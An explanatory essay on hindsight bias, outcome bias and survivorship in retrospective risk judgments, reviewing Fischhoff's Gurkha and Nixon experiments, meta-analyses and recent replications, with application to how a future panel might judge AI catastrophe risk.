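# Hindsight bias, outcome bias and survivorship in retrospective judgments of past risk

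## What it means to judge a past risk

People often have to judge, after the fact, how likely something was. A jury decides whether a railway company should have expected a derailment, and historians argue over how close the Cold War came to a nuclear exchange. Psychologists have studied such retrospective judgments since the 1970s and have mainly found that people who know how events turned out judge the earlier stages differently from people who do not. Statisticians and philosophers worry about a separate problem, which is that some dangers kill the people who could have testified to them. Both problems affect how people judge dangers that never came to pass, which later this century may include the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

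Fischhoff (2003) briefly raised the basic difficulty in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 article. Suppose someone claims that the chance of a thermonuclear war during the 1960s was zero, 7% or 98.6%. The decade happened only once, without such a war, and that outcome cannot prove any of these figures wrong because it is compatible with every probability except 100%.

### Three questions in "how likely was it?"

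Some of the trouble comes from the question itself, which can mean at least three things. An invented surgical case pulls them apart.

A man needs an operation. His hospital has records of 1,000 earlier patients like him, of whom 50 died, and nothing else in his file is relevant to his risk. To calm him, his surgeon tells him that the risk of death is 1%. The man dies. Years later, researchers discover that one in ten such patients has a heart defect that no test could detect at the time, that 30% of patients with the defect die in this operation, and that he had it.

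The *chance* of his death was 30%, which is how likely the actual process was to cause it, whether or not anyone knew. The *warranted probability*, which is the probability supported by the evidence available at the time, was 5%. The probability that somebody actually stated was 1%. Each figure correctly describes something different, and all three would be the same if he had lived.

Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability: a physical one, which applies to systems in the world whatever anyone thinks, evidential support, and a person's degree of confidence. A stated figure is only a rough guide to confidence, since this surgeon may privately have believed 5%. Some philosophers think that one of the three is basic and the others reduce to it, but keeping all three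 helps in judging the past because different facts determine each one.

Written records, where they exist, can settle what people stated. To find the warranted probability, a later judge has to reconstruct the evidence available at the time and reason from it, and competent judges may disagree about what it supported. Chance is the hardest of the three to establish. When a process repeats, frequencies are a good guide to chance, but a coin tossed only once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it applies to the 1960s, which happened only once.

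Even where there are many cases, someone has to choose which ones to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's probability of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or male non-smokers. This is called the reference class problem, where a reference class is the set of cases used to calculate a frequency. The surgical example has this problem too, because its 30% figure is an average over carriers, and carriers over sixty may well do worse. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. Most people find that hard to accept, and it seems natural to think that a nuclear war in 1962 had *some* chance of happening, even if nobody can say what it was.

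Knowing whether an event happened does not reveal how likely it was either. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a rational person who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen. The principle needs an exception for people with information that bears on the event other than through its chance. Someone who has seen a coin land heads should be certain that it landed heads, although the chance was one half. Anyone who judges a past risk knowing the outcome falls under this exception, and has to think about the chance of an event while already knowing whether it happened.

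### Odds and conditional probability

Odds make these judgments easier to compare. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Doubling the odds of a 10% event gives 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11 or about 18%. Doubling the odds of a 50% event gives 2 to 1, or about 67%. The same factor therefore adds about 8 percentage points at 10%, 17 at 50%, and only about one at 1%. Odds are useful for measuring how far news shifts someone's estimate because they can always be doubled, even when the probability is already 60%. Doubling is also a realistic example, since it is roughly the average shift that Fischhoff found when he told readers how an episode had ended.

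The second is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The formula is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided that B has a probability above zero. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6. Given that it has landed on an odd number, the probability that it shows 1 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

If the 1,000 earlier patients match the later findings exactly, 100 of them carried the defect and 30 of those died, while 20 of the other 900 died. Before anyone knows the result, the probability that a given patient is a carrier is 10%. His death is strong evidence of the hidden defect, because it raises that probability to 60% (30 of the 50 who died). His survival is weak evidence against it, because it lowers the probability only to a little over 7% (70 of the 950 who lived).

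A reviewer can legitimately learn from an outcome. Suppose she knows about the defect and knows that the man died, but not whether he was a carrier. She should put the chance of his death at about 19%, because there is a 60% probability that he faced a risk of 30% and a 40% probability that he faced one of about 2%. Without the news of his death she would have said 5%, so she is right to raise her estimate. The warranted probability stays the same, however, because it depends on the evidence the surgeon had at the time.

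Fischhoff and Beyth describe a purer case, in which an urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. The first four draws give two reds and two blues, so the probability of blue on the fifth is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, one should then rate the probability of that draw above 50%, because the draw is itself evidence about the urn. (If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the new figure is 4/7, or about 57%.) But they doubted that much real-life hindsight works this way. They suspected that people mostly make the past look less surprising than it was and mistake this for wisdom.

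### Three distortions

*Hindsight bias* distorts probability estimates by leading people to assign a known outcome a higher earlier probability than people do, or did, without knowing it. For example, two groups of doctors might read a patient's file as it stood before his operation, with only one group told that he died. If both are asked what risk of death the file supported, and the uninformed group answers 5% while the informed group answers 10%, the informed group shows hindsight bias.

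*Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 research review by Roese and Vohs, describes the bias as the belief that an event is more predictable once it is known than it was before. The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, prefers to define it by how strongly someone thinks the earlier evidence supported the outcome. If the definition compares people who know the outcome with people who don't, researchers can measure the bias without knowing the correct probability. For example, they can measure the gap between one group's estimate of 5% and the other's of 10%, even for a one-off event such as a war.

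A gap between estimates made before and after the outcome is known does not by itself prove a mistake. The reviewer who wanted to know the chance was right to raise the estimate. Roese and Vohs separate error from sound judgment by what the person judging uses the knowledge for. In their example, a patient sues because her physician missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, holding a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray is excellent for deciding how to treat her now, but it is a poor guide to what the first physician could have known, which is all that matters legally in many countries.

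Hedden agrees that evidence can mislead, so an event that happened may rightly have had a low probability beforehand. But he argues that, after learning the outcome, it is often rational to raise somewhat our estimate of how probable the earlier evidence made it, for instance because a short case file rarely contains everything that the people involved knew. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* replies that empirical researchers have often recognised the principles behind his argument. His argument gives little reason for such a revision in the surgical example, where the file is complete by stipulation and the calculation is easy, but real cases are seldom like that.

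The doctors could also grade the decision to operate. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge has all the information that the decider had. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied it with medical decisions and monetary gambles, and their subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. This bias distorts the rating of the decision, and it can occur without any error about probability. A doctor may put the earlier risk at exactly 5% and still call the surgeon reckless because the man died. In practice, knowing the outcome can distort both the estimate of the risk and the rating of the decision. Henriksen, writing about investigations of medical error, warns that this knowledge can hide the uncertainty that staff faced and also bias the investigator's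 view of the care that led up to the outcome.

*Survivorship* is the distortion that arises when only cases that came through a danger can be observed or can report. It can occur without any faulty reasoning. Suppose the hospital writes to its 1,000 earlier patients to ask how the operation went. Only 950 are alive to reply, so a clerk who counted replies would conclude that nobody dies. That error is easy to catch, but a smaller one would remain even if every survivor learned the exact chance of death he or she had faced and reported it truthfully. The average risk over all 1,000 patients is 5%, but over the 950 survivors it is about 4.3%, because carriers faced a higher risk and a smaller share of them survived. Training the survivors to reason better would not remove this error, because it comes from the absence of the 50 patients who died.

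### Why ask a later panel, and whether there is anything to ask about

A forecast of human extinction cannot be tested the way most forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, someone can count the days it rained. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody remains to score the forecast, and if it does not, a forecaster who said 10% can point out that 10% events usually do not happen. Past experience offers little help, and Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that people may underestimate extinction risks precisely because humanity has never experienced an extinction event.

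Forecasters have looked for substitutes. One is reciprocal scoring, which rewards each forecaster for predicting what other forecasters will say. Another is a *retrospective panel*, a group of judges who meet at a later date and estimate how likely an event was at an earlier one. A prediction market on what experts in 2100 will say about AI risk is one attempt at this. Those experts should know far more about the technology than anyone does today, and their answer would give present forecasters something to predict. But such a panel can meet only in a *surviving world*, a possible future in which the catastrophe did not happen, so its members are in the same position as the 950 patients.

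A more basic worry is that no reliable number exists for the panel to find. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does. They see no similar cases for extinction by AI, because the proposed candidates, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, give no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to derive the figure from a trusted theory. That works tolerably for asteroids, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model.

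That leaves personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Track records cannot settle who is right. In a thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better.

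I think they are right about the weakness of the numbers, though the conclusion is easy to overstate.

It is hard to deny that these estimates are weak, but their weakness is no reason to favor a low one. As a reader commented beneath *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor do give separate reasons to suspect that the estimates are inflated, such as the kind of person who chooses to work on AI. They also say that their objection is empirical. They do not claim that unique events cannot have probabilities, and they allow that better grounds for an estimate could in theory be found.

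The argument poses a greater problem for the question about warranted probability than for the other two. If the evidence of the 2020s supports no particular figure, or only a very wide range, then a panel in 2100 cannot recover a precise one by looking back. The chance may be unknown today and still become easier to estimate, if later science explains how such systems behave and how near they came to disaster. The argument does not affect the stated probabilities, since the tournament's figures are on record whether or not they had any basis.

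## How knowing the outcome changes probability estimates

In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities the same short stories but told only some of the students an ending. Most later laboratory work on hindsight bias has used either this design or a second one he developed with Ruth Beyth.

### The Gurkha experiment

One of his stories, about 150 words from a history book, described the war that began in November 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave readers some reason to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to the plains, where enemies ran from a determined attack. British troops suffered from the heat and cold, and their officers grew cautious only after some sharp defeats.

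Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes below the passage: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement and a stalemate with one. Each student gave the outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%.

Each student received one of five versions at random. The foresight group read only the passage. Each of the four hindsight groups read the passage plus a final sentence presenting a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. The British actually won, so three of the hindsight groups read a false ending. Fischhoff had picked an obscure war so that students would believe the false endings. These endings let him check whether being told any outcome makes it seem more likely, or whether this happens only with the true outcome, which the facts in the passage might have favoured anyway. All five groups then judged how probable each outcome was, based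 on the passage.

These are the average answers of two groups of 20 English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Foresight group | Group that read of a British victory |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 15.3% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 13.4% |

The extra sentence raised the estimate for a British victory by 23.4 percentage points, from 33.8% to 57.2%. This multiplied the odds by roughly 2.6, from about 0.51:1 to about 1.34:1. Most of the increase came from the estimate for a stalemate without a settlement, which fell by 17 points. These readers still gave a total probability of more than 40% to outcomes that, as far as they knew, had not happened.

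Fischhoff ran the procedure six times. He used the Gurkha passage twice (once in English and once in Hebrew), an account of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 twice, and two psychotherapy cases once each. Each run had four possible outcomes, which gave 24 comparisons between a hindsight group and a foresight group. In all 24, the hindsight group gave the outcome it had read about a higher probability than the foresight group did. The mean difference was 10.8 points. The smallest was 3.6, and the largest was for the British victory shown in the table. Twenty-two of the differences were individually statistically significant.

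A little over 70% of the hindsight students gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the foresight group's average, but only 2.1% of all hindsight students called it certain. Nobody in the foresight groups called any outcome certain.

It seems reasonable to speak of foresight here, even though every student knew that the war was long over. Fischhoff had found in five other experiments that people gave the same estimates whether he set the events in the past or in the future.

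Learning that an outcome had happened multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96 on average across the 24 comparisons, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. This factor was largest for unlikely outcomes. The estimate for one possible ending of the Atlanta story rose from 11.2% to 30.6% when students read that it had happened, a factor of 3.5 in odds. The estimate for another rose from 43.8% to 50.8%, a factor of only 1.3. Part of this pattern may come from the small size of the groups. If 20 students who weren't told the outcome happen to rate it too low, it will look both unlikely and strongly affected by the news.

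A disaster that never came is an outcome that did not happen, and Fischhoff's data cover such outcomes too. The four probabilities add up to 100%, so when the reported outcome's probability rose by a mean of 10.8 points, the other three fell by about 3.6 points each on average. But the fall was uneven. Fischhoff printed full figures for four of the six runs, including 48 averages for outcomes that the students believed had not happened. Of these, 36 are lower than the foresight group's figure and 12 are higher.

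The exceptions are concentrated among outcomes that the foresight group had rated below 15%. For these, learning that something else had happened raised the average estimate in 8 of 12 comparisons. In the Atlanta story, for example, the average for one ending rose from 14.2% to between 18.5% and 21.4%, depending on which of the other three endings students had read about. The groups were small and each foresight figure is used in three comparisons, so this count is only suggestive. Still, it does not support the idea that an unlikely event always seems even less likely once people know that it did not occur.

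Students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew version, those who read of a British victory gave the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats an average of 5.78, while those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. The foresight group gave it 4.28. So knowing the outcome changed how students interpreted the evidence as well as their probability estimates.

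### Trying to set the outcome aside

Some of the shift in the first experiment could be learning from the outcome rather than error. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked for judgments that knowing the outcome should not have affected.

In Experiment 2, 80 statistics students read all four stories, each with an ending, and were asked to answer as if they did not know what had happened. If they could do this, their answers should have matched those of the foresight groups in Experiment 1. However, they gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the mean difference was 9.2 points. The mean difference in Experiment 1 was 10.8 points, but the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. Overall, the students' answers were also closer to those of the earlier hindsight groups (a median gap of 3.7 points) than to those of the foresight groups (6.4 points).

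The shift averaged 9.2 points but varied a lot between stories. Fischhoff's figures give a shift of about 14 points for one therapy case, 13 for the other, 8 for Atlanta and only 1 for the Gurkhas. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak Gurkha result except sampling error. The comparison was also less controlled than in Experiment 1, because the foresight figures came from students who had taken part earlier, some of them at a different university. Both weaknesses matter for the modern replications, which repeated this experiment.

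In Experiment 3, Fischhoff told 94 students from another statistics class that students elsewhere had judged the same stories without knowing the endings, and asked them to guess those students' answers. Students who knew an ending guessed higher for that outcome than students who did not in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. For one outcome of a therapy case, students who knew no ending guessed that the others had said 39.2%, while students who had read that it happened guessed 57.7%.

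The third experiment is the closest of the three to the work of a court or an inquiry, which has to decide what someone else could have foreseen. Its comparison group came from the same class, so the comparison is tighter than in Experiment 2. Together, the two experiments suggest that telling people to judge a risk as it looked at the time does little by itself to reduce the bias. Participants appear to have tried to follow the instruction, but they seem not to have known how much the outcome had already changed their view.

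### Remembering one's own forecast

Psychologists call the design of Experiments 2 and 3 hypothetical because people have to imagine not knowing the outcome. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the outcome, and then try to recall the forecast. The great advantage of this design is that researchers can check the recalled forecast against the written one. Someone who wrote 30% in February and remembers 50% in June has made a mistake, whatever they learned from events in between.

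The first test used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes for each trip. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trip, the researchers asked the same students, without warning, to recall the probabilities they had given and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then asked each student which events had happened. They scored the probabilities against the students' beliefs because students often disagreed with each other and with the press about what had taken place.

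About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when students recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Students tended to remember giving slightly lower probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had not happened. About 57% of students mostly remembered lower figures, which is too close to an even split to rule out chance. In one class, which answered questions about both trips, about 60% mostly remembered higher figures for these events.

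There is good evidence in the original data that people overestimate how strongly they had expected events that occurred, but poor evidence that they underestimate how strongly they had expected events that did not. Later summaries have often left out this difference. A book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence presents both findings to analysts as if the evidence for them were equally good, and Fischhoff's own short account of the study in 1975 does much the same.

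Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the median remembered probability for each kind of event. If x is the probability in per cent that a student first wrote down, the lines are

remembered = 54 + 0.37x, for events believed to have happened,

remembered = 7 + 0.63x, for events believed not to have happened.

For a student who first wrote 30%, the first line gives a remembered figure of about 65% if the event happened, about 35 points higher than the original forecast. The second line gives about 26% if the event did not happen, about 4 points lower.

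If a student gave a 5% chance to something that then did not happen, the second line puts the remembered forecast at about 10%. For non-events, the typical remembered figure is higher than the original whenever the original was below about 19%. Ordinary memory error probably explains this, since a person who half remembers a forecast of 5% has much more room to err upwards than downwards. The lines are also rough, because some of the medians behind them rest on five or fewer judgments.

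The Nixon trips may also have been an unusual case. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that the visits produced fewer concrete results than many observers had expected, so some students may have remembered being surprised by what did not happen. The trips could also still have fallen through when students made their early forecasts, a doubt that was easy to forget later. A different set of events could have shown a stronger effect for non-events. But for forecasts of a few per cent, the range of most estimates of catastrophe, this study provides no evidence that people remember having worried less than they did.

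Forgetting their original estimates also made the past look more predictable to the students and hid most of the evidence that they could be badly surprised. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But they remembered giving hardly any of the events that happened a probability below 30%.

The memory design also works with plain facts. Blank et al. describe a follow-up by Fischhoff in which people learned, for instance, that the story of Aladdin came from Persia rather than China, and then remembered having been more confident in that answer than they had been. Researchers call such general-knowledge items almanac questions and often use them because they are easy to write and score, though answering them is rather different from judging a war or an accident.

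The same people can show hindsight bias in recall but not in judgment. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memory of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 on average. But their ratings of how foreseeable the outcome was fell by 12.6 after they learned it, and their ratings of how inevitable it was fell by 8.5. A study that measured only foreseeability would have found the reverse of hindsight bias, so comparisons between studies need to account for what each one asked people to do.

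### The average over many studies

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert results to a standard measure before combining them. The most common is *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If *d* is 0.4, the average member of the hindsight group gives a higher estimate than about 66% of the foresight group, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

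Fischhoff did not report the effect size d, but he found that a little over 70% of the hindsight students exceeded the foresight average. On a bell curve, that corresponds roughly to a d slightly above 0.5.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give somewhat lower figures that nearly agree when converted to the same measure. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, which they called small. For two groups of equal size, it converts to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, took 252 effects from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42).

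The effect varies by task, even though the interval around the average of 0.39 is narrow. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real-world events and case histories. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, which would be surprising if people shifted their estimates mainly to protect their feelings. Both findings suggest a below-average effect for judgments of past dangers, which are real events with good or bad endings.

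Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated the practical consequences of an effect this small. They calculated that the bias might change no one's decision, or at most the decisions of 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what sort of outcome information people received. The upper end would matter a good deal in a jury room, where a few changed minds can decide a case.

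Because the effect depends on outcome information, a pooled d of 0.39, which averages many tasks, may not describe events that did not happen as well as it describes events that did. In the Nixon study, estimates shifted reliably only for events that people believed had occurred.

Both averages may be somewhat high because journals have tended to prefer positive results, and the 12 unpublished studies among the 95 may be too few to correct for this. New studies with large samples and plans fixed in advance offer a better check.

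### Replications that disagree

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe as very close replications of two classic experiments. The first repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2, in which people know the outcome and try to answer as if they did not, with 890 participants. The bias appeared clearly, with a mean d of 0.60, larger than would be expected from either meta-analysis.

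The second replication, with 608 people, repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), in which people read descriptions of scientific experiments and some also learned how an experiment had come out. The mean d in the replication was 0.40. People made prospective judgments, about what would happen rather than what had seemed likely before. The result therefore supports the wider claim that known results come to look expected, but it has less bearing on judgments of past risk than the first replication.

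The same Experiment 2 gave a very different result in Brazil. In *A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) tested 431 people and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. In an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons, d was 0.12. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly.

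The pooled figure needs some caution because it is not near the middle of its 95% confidence interval, where an estimate would ordinarily be. The preprint's abstract gives the interval as 0.07 to 0.37, which has a midpoint of 0.22. The estimate or one of the bounds may be a misprint. The interval as printed excludes zero, but it would include zero if the lower bound were meant to be, say, −0.07.

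An online atlas of replications lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study and classifies two as failures. The second failure is a 2024 work by Pinto, which, like the study by Seda and colleagues, combined the experiment with questions about depressive symptoms. Its sentence reporting no significance between "retrospective and prospective judgments in our sample" is almost identical to the one in Seda and colleagues' abstract. The two very probably describe the same or overlapping data, although nothing in the atlas confirms this. Until someone shows that the samples were separate, the fair count is one success and one failure.

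Chance probably does not entirely explain the difference between the two teams' results. With samples of 890 and 431, the gap between effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.12 is more than three times the standard error on any plausible division into groups. The Brazilian sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.60, but it was less likely to reveal a small effect in any single comparison. If the researchers split people evenly over five groups, as Fischhoff's design does, each group had about 86 members, and a true d of 0.2 would have reached significance only about a quarter of the time. The absence of significant differences is therefore good evidence against a large effect in that sample, but only weak evidence against a small one.

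The stories may be part of the explanation. Fischhoff's Experiment 2 gave a shift of about 14 points for one story and 1 for another, so an experiment built on these materials can produce a strong or weak effect depending on which stories contribute most to the result. Translation and local knowledge could also change the size of the effect. Brazilian readers may find a colonial war in Nepal or a near-riot in Atlanta more remote than other readers do, though it is hard to say whether that would strengthen or weaken the effect.

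The instruction to answer as if ignorant of the outcome may also explain part of the gap between estimates made with and without that knowledge. People trying to follow it may correct too little, enough or too much. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, the same people judged two scenarios, once with the outcome and an instruction to ignore it, and once without the outcome. The order differed between the scenarios, and everyone judged both again two weeks later. The results showed that the effect shifts easily with what people think the task requires. A small difference in wording, or in what participants thought the researchers wanted, might therefore explain a fair part of the gap.

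Another possible explanation is inattention. In this design, the outcome appears in only one sentence, and participants who skim past it can't be biased by knowing it. There is no evidence that this happened in Brazil, but it would produce the result found there.

Other recent work makes a true effect of zero unlikely. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people in total. Participants who learned that an action had led to harm judged the harm to have been more probable than did those who learned of a neutral outcome. The effect also appears in the memory design. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they had actually done, with a d of 0.36. This d is only loosely comparable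 with the others because it divides by the spread of the individual shifts rather than the spread of the answers. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 experiments, reports that later studies have found the bias in many kinds of laboratory and real-world settings, though a survey of that kind cannot establish its size.

### What size to assume

For an outcome that did happen, an effect size (d) of about 0.35 seems a reasonable working figure. The two meta-analyses give 0.35 and 0.39, and the effect is probably somewhat smaller for real cases than for almanac questions. The two direct replications of Experiment 2 average 0.44 when weighted by sample size, but that average is very uncertain because there are only two studies and their results differ so much. Any value from 0.1 to 0.6 is compatible with some good evidence.

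Fischhoff's students provide a way to convert these effect sizes into probabilities. Their mean shift of 10.8 points corresponded to a d of slightly over 0.5, so the standard deviation of their estimates was around 20 points. With that standard deviation, a d of 0.35 is a shift of about 7 points, and the range from 0.1 to 0.6 corresponds to shifts of 2 to 12 points. An outcome that people would have given a 25% chance in foresight would get about 32% in hindsight, which multiplies its odds by 1.4. Fischhoff's average shift from the same starting point multiplies them by about 1.7. His well-known doubling of the odds is therefore on the high side as a general rule.

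The 1.4 figure is harder to apply to an unlikely event that did not happen. Treating "it did not happen" as the known outcome and multiplying its odds by 1.4 would lower a 3% estimate for the event to about 2.2%. Fischhoff's data cannot rule out such a drop, because groups of 20 students were too small to detect a change of less than one percentage point. But estimates for the unlikely outcomes in his experiments rose more often than they fell, and the students who forecast Nixon's trips tended to remember their lowest forecasts for non-events as higher than they had been. On these experiments alone, it is reasonable to assume that the shift for such events is close to zero and that its direction is uncertain.

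## How hindsight bias arises and what reduces it

Experiments can show how far knowing the outcome shifts people's estimates without showing why. The cause matters for preventing the shift, because a remedy that protects memory does little for someone who made no earlier forecast.

### Three components

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. *Memory distortion* means remembering an earlier forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. *Inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen. *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted it.

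Some researchers treat the three components of hindsight bias (memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability) as levels, with foreseeability at the top, and expect anything that affects a higher level to affect the lower ones. They admit that the evidence for this is sparse, and other researchers treat the components as independent. Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, points out that someone can remember an election forecast perfectly and still be convinced that the result was inevitable. An event can also seem inevitable without seeming foreseeable, as when a bridge falls because of a crack that nobody could have found.

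Memory distortion will matter little to a panel that meets in 2100 to judge the risks of the 2020s, because few of its members will have made forecasts in the 2020s and they can look up other people's. Inevitability is a bigger problem because it distorts estimates of chance. If the catastrophe never happened, this bias would lead the panel to believe that it never could have happened. Foreseeability matters when the panel estimates the warranted probability, because it must decide what informed people could have known. Roese and Vohs define foreseeability by what people believe about their own ability to predict, but Fischhoff's students made much the same error when they guessed what other students had said.

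Foreseeability is also the component most open to wishful thinking, though studies have found effects in both directions. Laid-off workers thought the lay-offs less foreseeable than their remaining colleagues did. But in Israel's 1999 election, supporters of the losing candidate showed more hindsight bias than supporters of the winner. To explain the difference, Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a bad outcome protect themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen it, while bystanders flatter themselves that they did. Most members of a panel in 2100 would be bystanders to the 2020s, but a retired engineer or regulator might not be.

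### Anchoring on the outcome

The simplest explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it too little. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. When she is later asked for her original guess, she starts from 324, adjusts downwards and stops too soon, perhaps at 200.

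In an experiment by Schwarz and Stahlberg, some participants heard that their original answers had been close to the truth, and others heard that theirs had been too high or too low. Those who thought they had been close showed more hindsight bias. This fits anchoring, but it also suggests that people reason about what they must have said, and that the anchor influences them more when it seems a plausible guess.

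Warning people about hindsight bias has done little to reduce it, although people who adjust too little should adjust more when warned. In 1977, Fischhoff told people about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but it persisted. Bernstein and colleagues list several later studies with the same result. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *On Being Wise After the Event*, also conclude that warnings have had only limited success. These results agree with Fischhoff's earlier finding that telling people to ignore the outcome makes little difference.

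Removing the anchor works better. The bias disappeared when researchers discredited the answer they had given participants, although Blank, Musch and Pohl note that one such success involved rather artificial trivia questions. Casting doubt on the answer is not enough. Von der Beck describes work by Pohl in which the bias survived even when participants believed that the "answer" was just another person's estimate, and vanished only when the source was uncertain and the figure was highly implausible. This is little help to a panel in a world that survived, because its members can hardly doubt that they survived.

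### What comes to mind

Another explanation, the SARA model (Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring), attributes hindsight bias to the way memory works. It treats a person's knowledge of a topic as many separate pieces of information, linked with varying strength. Learning the outcome can strengthen the links to information that fits it. When the person later tries to reconstruct an earlier view, the outcome also guides the memory search toward such information, so the new estimate rests on a skewed sample. Contrary evidence may still be in memory, but it comes to mind less easily.

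Several experiments have found that people's thoughts and memories skew towards the outcome they have learned. Roese and Vohs describe one by Louie, in which people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen and had thoughts that mostly fitted that result. In another, by Carli, some people read that a romantic encounter had ended in rape. A week later they misremembered its earlier details in ways that fitted that ending.

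A better test of the model is an experiment by Yopchick and Kim, described by Bernstein and colleagues. Participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and judged how likely each side's victory would have looked to someone who did not know the result. Some also learned who had won and one further fact. These participants showed hindsight bias when the fact helped to explain the victory, such as the better discipline of the winning troops, but not when it was irrelevant, such as the direction in which an army had marched. When the fact favoured the losers, the bias reversed, and they rated the actual result as less likely than did participants who had not learned it. Simple anchoring cannot easily explain this pattern, because the outcome should have pulled estimates towards itself in all three cases. In SARA, the extra fact helps to determine which other memories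 come to mind.

If hindsight bias comes from a skewed sample of evidence, recalling the missing evidence should reduce it. Arkes and colleagues tested this in 1988 with clinicians who read a patient's symptoms and considered several diagnoses, including alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians then learned which diagnosis was correct. Some received no special instructions, while others had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. According to Roese and Vohs, giving reasons reduced the bias but did not remove it, so the paper's title, *Eliminating the hindsight bias*, slightly overstates the result.

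Roese and Vohs call this strategy "consider the opposite" and single it out as consistently effective, citing further successes in auditing, political analysis and legal judgment. Slovic and Fischhoff similarly found in 1977 that the bias shrank but persisted when they asked people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have come out the other way.

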